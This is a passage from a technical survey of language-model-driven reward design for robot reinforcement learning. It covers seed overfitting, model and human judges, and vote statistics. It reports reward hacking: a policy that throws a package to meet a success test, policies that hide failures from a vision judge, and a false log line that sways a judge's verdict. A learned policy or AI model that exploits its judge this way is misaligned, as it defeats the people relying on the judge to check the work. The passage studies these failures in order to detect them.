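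- On the pole task, the difference is too large and consistent to be noise between searches. Seed 42 may simply be a hard seed there. The shipped reward's score on seed 42 would help to settle this, but the results table leaves it blank.

The seed's difficulty can't fully explain the results, because on Ant the two systems' scores moved in opposite directions on the same seed. Eureka may have fitted seed 42 less closely. The original Eureka ranks candidates by their highest score during training, while the retest scored the finished policy, so a lucky peak in training may not affect the retest score. None of this is good evidence that Eureka's method protects against overfitting to a seed.

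Cardenoso and Caarls also report the "best" reward from each set of ten searches, but they picked it by its score on the four new seeds, so those seeds are no longer a clean test. For LEARN-Opt with given metrics, the best cabinet reward averaged 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.36 between seeds. The standard error of a four-seed average is therefore 0.18. If all ten rewards were equally good and equally noisy, picking the highest would add about 1.5 standard errors, or roughly 0.28, by luck. The shipped reward scored 0.36 without this selection. On Ant, the same calculation gives a gain of about 0.4 on a score of 7.49, which is a much smaller problem.

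### A trained policy or a reusable reward

Whether it matters that a reward is fitted to one algorithm, setting or seed depends on what the search is for. Cardenoso and Caarls distinguish between looking for a policy and looking for a reward function that works generally. If the goal is one trained policy, the reward is just a way to get it, and the designer keeps the benefit of a lucky training run because the network's weights no longer change. The policy still needs tests on new episodes, with different starting positions and objects, but the reward need not work with any other training seed.

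Fitting a reward to one algorithm, setting or random seed matters a great deal if anyone will train on the reward again. The robot may get a new gripper, a better algorithm may come out, or other researchers may want to repeat the experiment. Wang and colleagues, for example, released their generated reward functions so that others could rerun the training without calling a language model.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) makes the same distinction for rewards that a system learns from data, such as human preferences. An agent trained while the reward was being learned could behave well, but the finished reward failed to train a new agent from scratch. The paper argues that such reward-learning methods really learn policies, and that the reward is an aid in learning them.

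Fitting a reward to one algorithm can also bias comparisons between methods. Knox and colleagues note that a comparison of learning algorithms unfairly favours the one used to tune the reward. Booth and colleagues add that if someone tunes a reward with some component of an algorithm switched on, removing that component may lower performance even if it is no real improvement. Comparing a generated reward with a shipped one raises the same problem, because the generated reward was selected under the algorithm used in the test, while the shipped reward's weights may come from trial and error with an older algorithm.

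The result of the search also depends on its random seed. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) repeated a search over rewards and policy inputs five times. On its hardest grid puzzle, two searches found solutions that succeeded 76% and 69% of the time, and the other three stayed below 10%. With only one search per method, a comparison on that puzzle could favor either method.

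Booth and colleagues advise defining two rewards, one that states the real problem and one tuned to help a particular algorithm learn. Reward searches already make this split between the success metric F and the generated reward R.

### More seeds, more contexts and joint search

Training each candidate on several seeds is the most direct remedy. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) trains each of ten candidates on ten seeds in most of its environments. A model then judges rollouts from each candidate's median-ranked seed, so one lucky run can't get a candidate selected. This requires training 100 policies for ten candidates, while a full Eureka search trains 80 policies for 80 candidates.

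Extra seeds don't always produce a better choice. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) tuned an algorithm's settings instead of its reward, but used a similar process of training and selection. On a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, where lower scores are better, the settings chosen by a strong optimizer called DEHB scored 71 on the single seed used for tuning and 341 on ten new seeds. With five tuning seeds, the scores were 79 and 465. Plain random search overfitted much less, and its score on new seeds improved from 137 with one tuning seed to 99 with three. Eimer and colleagues conclude that more seeds help only up to a point, and recommend always keeping tuning and test seeds separate.

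If the aim is a reusable reward, it makes sense to vary the context as well as the seed. In the invented example from the discussion of the winner's curse, suppose that the real differences between the 40 reward functions have one part that carries over to other contexts (a standard deviation of 0.03) and another that is specific to one context (a standard deviation of 0.04). The true ranks in two contexts would then have a Kendall correlation of about 0.23, close to the figure for PPO and A2C.

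| How each of the 40 candidates trains | Training runs | Winner in a context the search used | Winner in a new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, one context | 40 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Eight seeds, one context | 320 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| One seed in each of eight contexts | 320 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Using eight seeds in one context is clearly better for someone who wants a policy there, but spreading the same 320 runs across eight contexts is slightly better for a reward that others will reuse. Both options take eight times as many runs, and the gains are modest.

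The choice of contexts also adds noise. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated choosing hyperparameters on some of six environments and testing them on all six. Conclusions varied noticeably less with three selection environments than with two.

A search can save compute by giving extra runs only to promising candidates. In a round of 16, it could train every candidate once, then give the top four three more runs each, with new seeds or different settings. That takes 28 runs instead of the 64 needed to train every candidate four times. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two-stage tuning of this kind as a reasonable place to start. It also proposes repeating the whole selection on new seeds, perhaps 100 times, to measure how much the outcome depends on luck. For 80 reward functions with three seeds each,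 100 repeats would take 24,000 training runs, which is too many for most robot tasks.

Another option is to search over the reward and the algorithm's settings together. Booth and colleagues suggest this because automated methods usually fix the reward first and tune everything else around it. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues tested this in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), using hand-written reward terms with adjustable weights. They averaged each candidate's results over three seeds and tested each winner on ten new seeds. The table shows the median distance travelled by a simulated humanoid.

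| What the search tuned | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default values) | 4,196 | 3,273 |
| Reward weights | 4,464 | 5,284 |
| Algorithm settings | 4,826 | 4,881 |
| Both | 5,433 | 6,033 |

Joint search had the same budget as the separate searches. This was equivalent to 133 full training runs for PPO, which took about 36 hours on this task, and 80 for SAC, which took about 60 hours. Joint search did not always help. On Ant with PPO, tuning the reward and the settings together gave 8,049, compared with 8,111 for tuning the settings alone.

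Searching for reward weights and algorithm settings together can produce a better policy, but it doesn't make the reward more portable, because the weights and settings are chosen to suit each other. In a moon-landing game, Dierkes and colleagues found that the best weight on the distance term depended strongly on the algorithm's settings. Anyone who reuses a reward from a joint search should therefore also reuse the settings found with it.

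## Replacing the success metric with a model's judgement

Most of the searches described so far need a success metric, but some tasks don't have one. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted a video game racing agent that would win while "maintaining good sportsmanship". They argue that writing a formula for this can be as hard as writing the reward function, and that having people assess every candidate largely defeats the purpose of automating the search.

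*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) found an existing success metric too narrow. A simulated humanoid was supposed to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it smoothly to a target. The benchmark counts any delivery within 10 cm of the target as a success, and one of Eureka's rewards produced a humanoid that threw the package there.

Both teams had a model rank the policies instead. F no longer plays a part in choosing the winner, but selection is as strong as before and now acts on the judge's score. The winner's curse still applies, and selection still favours anything the judge wrongly rewards.

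### Scoring frames against subtasks

Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, follows Eureka's loop but adds a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text. GPT-5 does all the writing and judging.

1. The model splits the instruction into subtasks. The package task has seven, including one for placing both hands on the rear of the box.
2. It writes four or eight reward functions with components for the subtasks, and each function trains a policy.
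3. The search records three rollouts of each policy. The model receives frames from each rollout, scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score.
4. The candidate with the highest average over subtasks and rollouts wins.
5. The model can reword one subtask to make it clearer. It then revises the winning reward function for the next of five rounds.

In one round, the humanoid delivered the package by leaning its torso on it. The judge scored hand contact 0.5, and the model reworded that subtask to require both hands. It also changed the reward so that moving the package forward counted only while both hands touched it. The humanoid reached full success within two rounds, while its alignment score, a rating of how well it followed the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Success rate could not have guided that improvement because it was already at its maximum.

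Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies had an average alignment of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, which used the same model and training budget. RDA's success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's. On 12 simpler arm tasks, RDA scored 0.95 on alignment and 0.90 on success, compared with 0.87 on both for Eureka. In a test on two tasks, adding the visual analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so most of the gain came from looking at the rollouts.

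The alignment scores come from GPT-4.1, not from people. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the judge to reduce bias, but both models are given nearly the same question and the same kind of evidence. If both fail to detect a flaw, selection can favor it and the reported alignment will rise too. Success rate is a more independent check, and it did not improve over Eureka on the humanoid tasks.

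RDA also doesn't fully withhold the success test. Its prompts give the reward writer the success condition and ask for a large bonus when the policy meets it. The judge receives the reward code and the value of each component over time. In one published example, the judge cites a success bonus of zero as evidence that the robot never plugged in a charger.

### Metrics that a model writes

LEARN-Opt, the system that Cardenoso and Caarls compared with Eureka, writes its success metric in two steps. A planning step reads descriptions of the robot and the objective and proposes a measurement. A coding step writes one function that computes the measurement from recorded states and actions, and another that ranks candidates by the result. The system repeats both steps to get three independent analyzers, which it keeps for the rest of the search. In each round, every analyzer votes for one candidate,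 and the system selects the majority choice.

LEARN-Opt's results with human-written metrics show how much performance it loses by using model-written ones. The table gives averages over ten searches, measured on the seed used for the search, with the standard deviation between searches in brackets.

| Task and measure | Model-written metrics | Human-written metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Ant: average speed | 6.27 (2.40) | 8.12 (0.42) |
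| Humanoid: average speed | 4.93 (0.67) | 5.33 (0.32) |
| Franka cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 (0.36) | 0.38 (0.37) |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.64 (0.54) | 0.35 (0.07) |

On Ant and the quadcopter, results were much less consistent with model-written metrics than with human-written ones, and the same pattern appeared with fresh seeds. The best searches with model-written metrics were nearly as good as the best with human-written metrics, so Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running several searches and keeping the best result. But they used the human-written metrics to identify the best result, and someone who needs LEARN-Opt to write the metrics would not have those.

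In a replay of 150 sets of candidates, the vote agreed with the human-written metric on the winner more often as the number of analyzers rose to three, and then agreement levelled off. Agreement fell when each analyzer used more metrics, perhaps because the first metric a model proposes is usually the most direct one. Voting can outweigh one odd metric, but all the analyzers work from the same descriptions, so an error in those descriptions can mislead all of them.

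A metric written as code can at least be tested like any other scorer, for example on trivial and near-miss policies. A vision model's rating is harder to test this way because it can change with the camera angle or the wording of the prompt, even for the same policy.

### Choosing between pairs of racing agents

The Gran Turismo system compares agents two at a time. In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten reward functions, a filter keeps five, and the system trains an agent with each. A vision-language model receives paired 15-second clips from two agents, along with game data, and describes what each agent does. A language model reads the descriptions of up to three minutes of driving and picks the better agent. After all ten pairings, a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from wins and losses, ranks the five agents. One of the researchers then watches the winner and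 writes comments for the next round.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran ten searches with this system and ten with each of two variations. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five agents trained on GT Sophy's reward. GT Sophy is an existing superhuman agent whose reward experts refined.

| Who selects | Who comments | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
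|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from five candidates | Person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Nobody (one candidate per round) | Person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model, from five candidates | Model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

With ten searches each, the difference between 10 and 8 valid agents could easily be chance, but the drop to 3 is much less likely to be. Without a person's comments, the agents tended to break the limits on contact and leaving the course, even though the judge's instructions mentioned rules and sportsmanship. Selection by a model may have helped, but the person's comments did more to keep the agents within the rules.

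The judge looks better when tested on its own. Ten people familiar with the game compared pairs of agents from the searches, and the judge agreed with them 74.1% of the time, while they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. But these pairs came from searches that a person was guiding, so the test doesn't measure how the judge performs once a search has drifted without that guidance.

The filter keeps the reward functions that agree best with the judge's earlier preferences. It probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 preferences to predict results clearly better than guessing, and each search collected only ten per round.

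The system was also useful where no metric existed. One search produced agents that raced in reverse, and another produced agents that drifted around corners, although the researchers can't say how close these agents were to the best possible.

### Testing a judge-led search against the benchmark

If a benchmark score exists but the search never uses it, the score becomes a separate test of the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides the largest test of this kind. Its developers built a method called ERA-U by adding five features to RDA:

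- The model describes its design idea before writing the code.
- Each policy counts at the moment in training when it earned the most of its own reward.
- The judge gives a continuous score, and gives it twice.
- The judge receives data on the simulator's state as well as video frames.
- A new candidate replaces the current best only if it scores higher.

Claude Opus 5 both wrote the rewards and judged the policies. Over 21 tasks, ERA-U ranked above every earlier method that used a benchmark signal, except REvolve. But the paper's overall chart places ERA-U second, ahead of REvolve, so the two are best treated as about equal. The developers had tuned ERA-U's design on four of the 21 tasks, but its position held when they left those tasks out.

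This is strong evidence that a model's judgement can guide a search, because the benchmark scores should have been worse if selection had mainly exploited the judge's mistakes.

Comparing ERA-U with a second method, ERA-S, shows how much performance is lost by using the judge. The only difference is that ERA-S ranks candidates by the reference reward, or by the success flag on Meta-World. ERA-S ranked first overall and had the highest average on nine of the 20 tasks where the methods' results differed, compared with three for ERA-U. The comparison favors ERA-S on Meta-World because it selects candidates by the same flag that is used to compute the benchmark score.

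A high benchmark score also doesn't mean the judge improved the policies' behavior. No method, including ERA-U, consistently produced behavior that was both successful and natural on Assistax or HumanoidBench.

### Why errors at the top matter most

The same paper compared the judge's completion ratings with the benchmark scores. People's ratings deviated from the scores by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy scored low, medium or high. The judge was about as accurate as people on low-scoring policies and slightly more accurate on medium ones, but its average deviation rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring ones.

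Most of that error must come from underrating good policies. A policy that scores 0.8 can be overrated by at most 0.2, so an average deviation of 0.42 requires many ratings that are far too low. *OSCAR* (2026), which generates robot video, tested its judge on 100 real clips with human labels and found the same tendency. The judge recognized 90% of the failures but missed about a third of the successes.

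A search can tolerate large errors in judging bad candidates as long as it doesn't choose them. Errors among the best candidates matter more, because the winner is one of them and their true success rates are closest together. Suppose that early in a search the candidates' true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15. By the formula used for the winner's curse, 0.30² / (0.30² + 0.15²) = 80% of the winner's lead in the judge's scores reflects a higher true success rate. In a later round, when most candidates succeed and the standard deviation of their true success rates is 0.05, that share falls to 10% with the same judge. If the judge's errors also double, it falls to 3%.

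These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be smaller. Underrating every good policy by the same amount would not change their order, and an average deviation doesn't show whether the ratings were uniformly low or erratic. The benchmark isn't always right either, especially about HumanoidBench's flailing gaits. But people also rated the high-scoring policies, and their ratings deviated from the benchmark much less.

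Improving a policy can also leave behind the failures that a judge is worst at detecting. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to put a cube in a tray, using only the simulator's verdicts. A fixed judge separately recorded whether each attempt succeeded. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. But among failures in which the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor, the share that the judge accepted as successes rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. After training, more of these cubes were below the tray's rim, which hid the gap underneath from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with the cube above it.

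The training still cut undetected failures of this kind from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. But that experiment did not reward policies for fooling the judge. A search that ranks policies by the judge's assessment would favor one that stopped just below the rim.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a visual judge's score for a task in which a robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's success signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. The judge separated successes from failures well overall because most failures were obvious, but it could barely distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one. A rising success rate is therefore not enough to show that a judge is sound.

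Luo and colleagues offer a check that needs no further training. They sort rollouts from an early policy by outcome and average the judge's score for each outcome. A type of failure that scores well above the rollouts it could replace will probably become more common. The check predicted the result in all nine of their studies.

### What to show the judge

The judge has to be able to see the outcome. While preparing their human study, BIRD's developers found that the judge had scored clips in which the camera hid whether the policy did the task, so they rendered the clips again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions, which would mislead the reward writer and the judge in the same way. Before the search starts, someone should watch a few clips from each camera and confirm that a success and a near miss look different.

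Frames also leave out most of an episode. BIRD's judge received 20 evenly spaced frames from each of three rollouts. In a 1,000-step episode that is one frame every 50 steps, so a brief, violent contact would usually fall between frames, and a frame that caught it wouldn't show its force. BIRD's developers recommend giving the judge relevant measurements, such as velocity for a speed task. The Gran Turismo results support this. The judge agreed with people 63.0% of the time from video alone, 71.5% from game data alone and 74.1% from both.

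These measurements should come from the simulator rather than the candidate's code. RDA's judge reads component values that the candidate's code calculates and names, so a faulty term called "hand contact" could lead the judge to conclude that the hands are touching the box. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) gives an example of text overriding images. A model correctly judged from the frames alone that a robot was losing progress, but after the researchers added a false log line reporting success, it judged that the robot was making progress.

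BIRD's tests of 30 design choices found no clear gain from asking a model to judge the same behaviour repeatedly. Repetition averages out random variation in the answers, but if the camera view hides the gap under a cube, none of the answers can take that gap into account. It is better to use the extra call to judge the view from a second camera. Rewording the task description may also help, since *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that such models can score the same behaviour differently when the description is paraphrased.

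RDA and ERA-U use the judge's explanations to revise the reward, so the explanations need checking separately from the scores. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), four models classified why robot policies succeeded or failed, and their average accuracy ranged from 28% to 52%. They often reported an attempted grasp when the gripper had touched nothing. A wrong explanation can't by itself get a candidate selected, but it can waste the next batch of candidates on a problem that doesn't exist.

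### Keeping the original metric as a test

A designer who has a success metric can use it either to rank candidates or as an independent test of the winner, but not both. Keeping it out of the ranking lets the designer use it to check the judge, but ERA-S's lead over ERA-U suggests that this weakens the search somewhat.

For a task like the package delivery, where the metric is sound but incomplete, it makes sense to rank by success first and let the judge choose among candidates that succeed about equally often. The judge then can't promote a policy that fails, but it still influences how the robot does the task. The final test needs a different measurement, such as the package's peak speed, which would show whether the robot threw it.

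If the judge does all the ranking, the withheld metric is most useful when the search logs it every round without showing it to the model or using it to choose a winner. If the judge's score keeps rising while the metric falls, that is a reason to stop and watch the rollouts. The score and the metric can also diverge because the metric is wrong, as it would be if it gave full marks for throwing the package.

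## People as judges, inside the loop and outside it

People can recognize a gait they like without being able to write a formula for it, so they are an alternative to a success metric or a model judge. If they rank candidates or comment on them before the next revision, they steer the search, and their approval becomes its target. They can't also test the search well, because it has already selected for what they like and for flaws they don't notice. That test needs people who see only the finished policy and whose opinions don't change it.

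### Five reward functions and four comments

Because F may not capture what people want, Ma and colleagues also tried using a person's comments to guide Eureka in making a simulated humanoid run. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and the person's comment replaced the automatic summary of training statistics. With one candidate per round there was nothing to rank, so the person affected the result only through GPT-4's revisions.

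| Reward function | The person's comment |
|---|---|
| 1 | The humanoid does a forward squat jump and should run |
| 2 | The legs now alternate, but the torso is very low, like a duck walk |
| 3 | It hops forward on one foot |
| 4 | The code no longer has the penalty for a low torso, so put it back |
| 5 | None (final version) |

Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that writing them would not require expertise. But the fourth comment is about the code, and only someone who reads reward functions would have made it.

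Even that reader let a faulty term through. From the second version on, the code includes a penalty labelled as applying when both feet are off the ground. According to the observation code printed in the paper, the two values it reads are joint forces, and the force-sensor readings start 21 entries later. The term also sums its result over all the simulated robots, so every robot gets the same penalty and can learn little from it about keeping a foot down. The humanoid still learned to run, so approving of a policy's behaviour doesn't establish that the reward code does what its comments describe.

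Twenty students from outside the project then watched two videos in random order. One showed the final policy from this exchange, and the other showed the policy from the best reward Eureka had found using F, which measures forward speed in this task. Fifteen preferred the policy steered by comments, whose gait Ma and colleagues describe as safer and more stable. A search that ranked by F would have discarded this policy because it ran 26% slower (5.58 versus 7.53).

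If people had no preference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the slower runner is 51% to 91%. That interval accounts only for differences between people, because all 20 watched the same two videos. The vote is good evidence that one policy looked better than the other, but much weaker evidence that comments usually produce better gaits, since a different person's comments or another training run could have changed the result.

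### Votes as the fitness score

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) had people do the ranking too. Their tasks were driving a car through a simulated neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand.

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and a policy trains on each. The system assigns them at random to 13 islands, which is just over one candidate per island on average.
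2. Ten evaluators each watch 20 pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds. For each pair, they pick the better clip or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for aspects that are satisfactory or need improvement.
3. An Elo rating, the system used for chess players, converts the votes into a fitness score for each policy.
4. GPT-4 writes the next 16 functions, either by changing one component of a parent or by combining two parents. Its prompt includes the ticked boxes, turned into sentences.
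5. A new function stays if its rating is at least its island's average. Candidates occasionally move between islands. After seven generations, the policy with the highest rating wins.

A full search trains 112 policies and collects 1,400 votes. Every policy starts with a rating of 1500. If policies A and B have ratings a and b, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

After the vote, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If two policies are both rated 1500, a vote for either one moves each rating by 16 points. If a policy rated 1600 loses to one rated 1400, its rating drops by 24 points.

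When people score policies out of ten, their standards change as the policies improve. Pairwise votes avoid this problem. Hazra and colleagues also compare policies from different generations, so old votes remain useful.

Votes are noisy too, so the winner's curse still applies. Suppose all 200 votes in a generation compared pairs of its 16 new policies. Each policy would appear in 25 comparisons on average, and chance alone would give its win rate a standard deviation of about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10. The luckiest of 16 equally good policies would then win about 68% of its comparisons. The winner's rating from the search therefore overstates how much people will like it.

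Hazra and colleagues dealt with this by recruiting, for the final comparison, evaluators who had not steered any search. They also built a version of Eureka that people steered, so that both search methods could have the same kind of human guidance. The automatic versions used a hand-written success metric and training statistics instead.

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
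| REvolve, steered by people | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| Eureka, steered by people | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

From these gaps, the Elo formula predicts that when people steer both methods, REvolve's policy would win 61% of votes against Eureka's on driving, 54% on the humanoid and 60% on the door. These leads are modest, and the ratings have no error margins. On the humanoid, one more vote for Eureka's policy over REvolve's would have reversed their order. On driving, one more vote for REvolve's policy over the human driver would have done the same.

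The benefit of human steering is more consistent. The steered version had a higher rating than the automatic one in all six comparisons, by 46 to 123 points. It also scored higher on the hand-written success metrics, even though only the automatic searches ranked candidates by those metrics.

Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback carried too little information on the humanoid and door tasks, where the metric measured only speed or the number of steps to success. That is plausible, but people replaced both the automatic ranking and the automatic feedback at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also used only two random seeds. The Gran Turismo searches suggest that feedback matters, since replacing a person's comments with a model's made agents much more likely to break the limits on contact and leaving the course.

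REvolve performed strongly in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, but that comparison tested an automated variant that used benchmark scores instead of human votes. The result supports keeping several populations, but it isn't evidence for having people judge them.

### One volunteer and six videos

Human steering can require far fewer votes. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes six working reward functions per round, and a person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. Both choices go back to the model with the training statistics. Five rounds and a final choice among the winners amount to 49 comparisons.

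Yu and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. The baseline was the best of 30 reward functions written without feedback. Steering by volunteers raised the final task score by about 18% on average, compared with 27% when the best and worst candidates were chosen by task score. Much of both averages comes from a quadcopter task whose scores are close to zero, so small differences become large percentages. On the other four tasks, the average gains were 9% with volunteers and 21% with the task score.

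This gap could appear even if the volunteers made no mistakes. The result is measured with the same score that the automatic version uses to make its choices, so a volunteer who preferred a steadier but slower runner would appear to do worse.

Some choices do look like errors, though. *The Role of Human-in-the-Loop Preferences in Reward Function Learning for Humanoid Tasks*, another account of this method, describes a volunteer who watched six running humanoids without knowing their scores. The volunteer correctly picked the slowest, which scored 0.192, as the worst. When choosing the fastest, the volunteer narrowed the options to the two best but then picked the one that scored 4.520 over the one that scored 5.937. As with the model judges, good candidates were harder to tell apart from each other than from bad ones.

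Human judgement was most useful where no metric existed. When the task was to jump like a human, early policies made the humanoid lift one leg and push off with the other. After volunteers gave feedback, it bent both legs and jumped with them. Yu and colleagues asked 20 other people to judge the result, and a clear majority preferred it to one produced without feedback.

### How well raters agree

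If two people rate the same clip differently, at least one rating is a poor guide to what other people would think. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. People apparently agree more on whether a drawer is open than on how a robot arm should open it.

Averaging over more raters helps. If one rating has a correlation of r with another, the average of k ratings has a reliability of about

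k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

It takes two raters to reach 0.9 on completion and eight on naturalness, so one person's opinion of a gait is a noisy signal for choosing between candidates.

Disagreement between raters also weakens the correlation between their ratings and any other measure. BIRD's developers found that the benchmark score correlated less with naturalness (0.47) than with completion (0.58), and concluded that the benchmark is less closely tied to naturalness. A standard correction divides each figure by the square root of the agreement between raters, which raises both to about 0.64. This correction suits clips with one rating each, and most clips in this study seem to have had one, since HumanoidBench's 67 clips received only 73 naturalness ratings. The correction is rough, partly because the two figures cover different sets of clips, but the original difference may come from the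 raters rather than the benchmark.

The raters' confidence also varied by task. They were highly confident in all 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, where the policies obviously flailed, but in only 60% of those on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax. Asking raters how sure they are takes a few seconds and shows which clips need more ratings.

Raters who watch the same video can agree and still be wrong, because they miss the same things. More raters would not have helped in any of the following cases. Nobody could tell from a clip how hard the scratching robot was pressing on the patient's arm. Forward speed is hard to judge when the gait is strange. Yu and colleagues dropped a task in which a robot dog had to follow changing speed commands, because people couldn't tell from the video whether it did.

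### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

People can also judge recorded behaviour before any policy trains on a candidate reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of situations and actions, much like a rollout. The person ranks some pairs of trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by total discounted reward. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's rank correlation, again between −1 and 1, that allows for ties:

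(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

The method can also rank mixtures of outcomes, which makes it useful for judging risk. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward function totals 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked.

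Most people would rather leave the car parked. If a person agrees with the reward function on every other pair, five of the six pairs match and one is reversed, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Raising the crash penalty above 90 would fix the disagreement, because the reward function would then rank parking higher.

Unlike the EPIC distance, the coefficient doesn't need a reference reward. It also isn't affected by changes that make no real difference, such as doubling every reward. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the same is true of potential-based shaping, a common technique that adds a bonus for moving to a more promising state and subtracts it for moving back. Over an endless trajectory, these bonuses cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they can't change the order of trajectories with the same start. In clips cut off at a fixed time, a term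 for the final state also remains and can change the order.

They tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty grid. Participants' success rate at choosing rewards that trained good policies was 41% higher with the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions. They also reported 1.5 times less mental effort, and 82% preferred having the coefficient. The study is small, and reading reward code is a weak baseline because over half of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study submitted an invalid reward for this grid. The study also doesn't show whether the coefficient helps people choose better than watching a trained policy does.

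In a reward search, the coefficient would be most useful as a screen before training. Someone could rank 20 stored rollouts once, including near misses and known exploits, and the search could then check every candidate against that ranking with very little compute. But a reward that ranks finished behaviour correctly may still be too sparse to learn from. And if the search selects for a high coefficient, those 20 rollouts become a target, and they don't protect against an exploit that none of them contains.

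### Running a human test of the winner

People are often most useful when they judge the winner after the search has finished. They should compare it with a policy that someone might use instead, such as one trained on the reference reward.

Raters watch two clips side by side without knowing which policy produced which, and the software randomizes left and right. Both clips should have the same starting position, camera and length. Rollouts should be drawn at random, because a researcher who picks a typical one will tend to pick a good one. The clips should come from several training runs of each reward.

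The raters who vote should not have ranked candidates, written comments or designed the reward. For a robot that works around patients, some raters should be people who care for patients, since students may not notice what matters.

Asking raters only which clip is better leaves each of them to decide how to weigh speed against stability. It is better to write separate questions about whether the robot did the task, whether it moved as expected and whether the rater would stand next to it. Each question should allow "no difference" and "can't tell" as answers. Many "can't tell" answers mean the camera angle needs fixing.

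The simulator should log peak contact force, speed and distance to people on the same rollouts, because viewers can't measure these from video. The team should set limits on them before the vote. A policy that breaks a limit should fail however many people vote for it, because a dangerous force would still be unacceptable to the patient.

**Enough votes.** Let p be the share of voters who truly prefer the winner. To have an 80% chance of detecting the preference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of votes needed is about

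n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True preference for the winner | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 75% | 29 |

A vote of 20 people, like Eureka's, would detect a true preference of 75% only about 62% of the time. Confirming the 54% preference implied by REvolve's lead on the humanoid would take more than 1,000 votes. These figures exclude ties, so if one vote in five is a tie, 25% more votes are needed.

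The formula also assumes that votes are independent, but one rater's votes tend to resemble each other. If each rater casts m votes and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of votes needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 votes per rater and an assumed correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95. Detecting a 65% preference then takes about 166 votes, or nine raters.

More raters can't make up for too few training runs. A simple way to account for luck in training is to train a policy on each reward ten times, pair each run from one reward with a run from the other, and record which policy most raters prefer in each pair. A reward would need to win at least nine pairs to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, because a split of 8–2 or wider happens by chance about 11% of the time.

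When a vote fails, the team is tempted to revise the reward and ask again, which puts the panel inside the loop. If people have no real preference, each test has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the new policy, and the chance of this happening at least once in five attempts is about 12%. Recruiting a new panel each time doesn't change this, so the team should decide before the first vote how many attempts it will allow.

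## Testing and reporting the reward that won

Besides asking people, most papers test the winning reward with a score, usually F, the same metric used to select it. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Their evaluation removes some, but not all, of the bias that selection creates.
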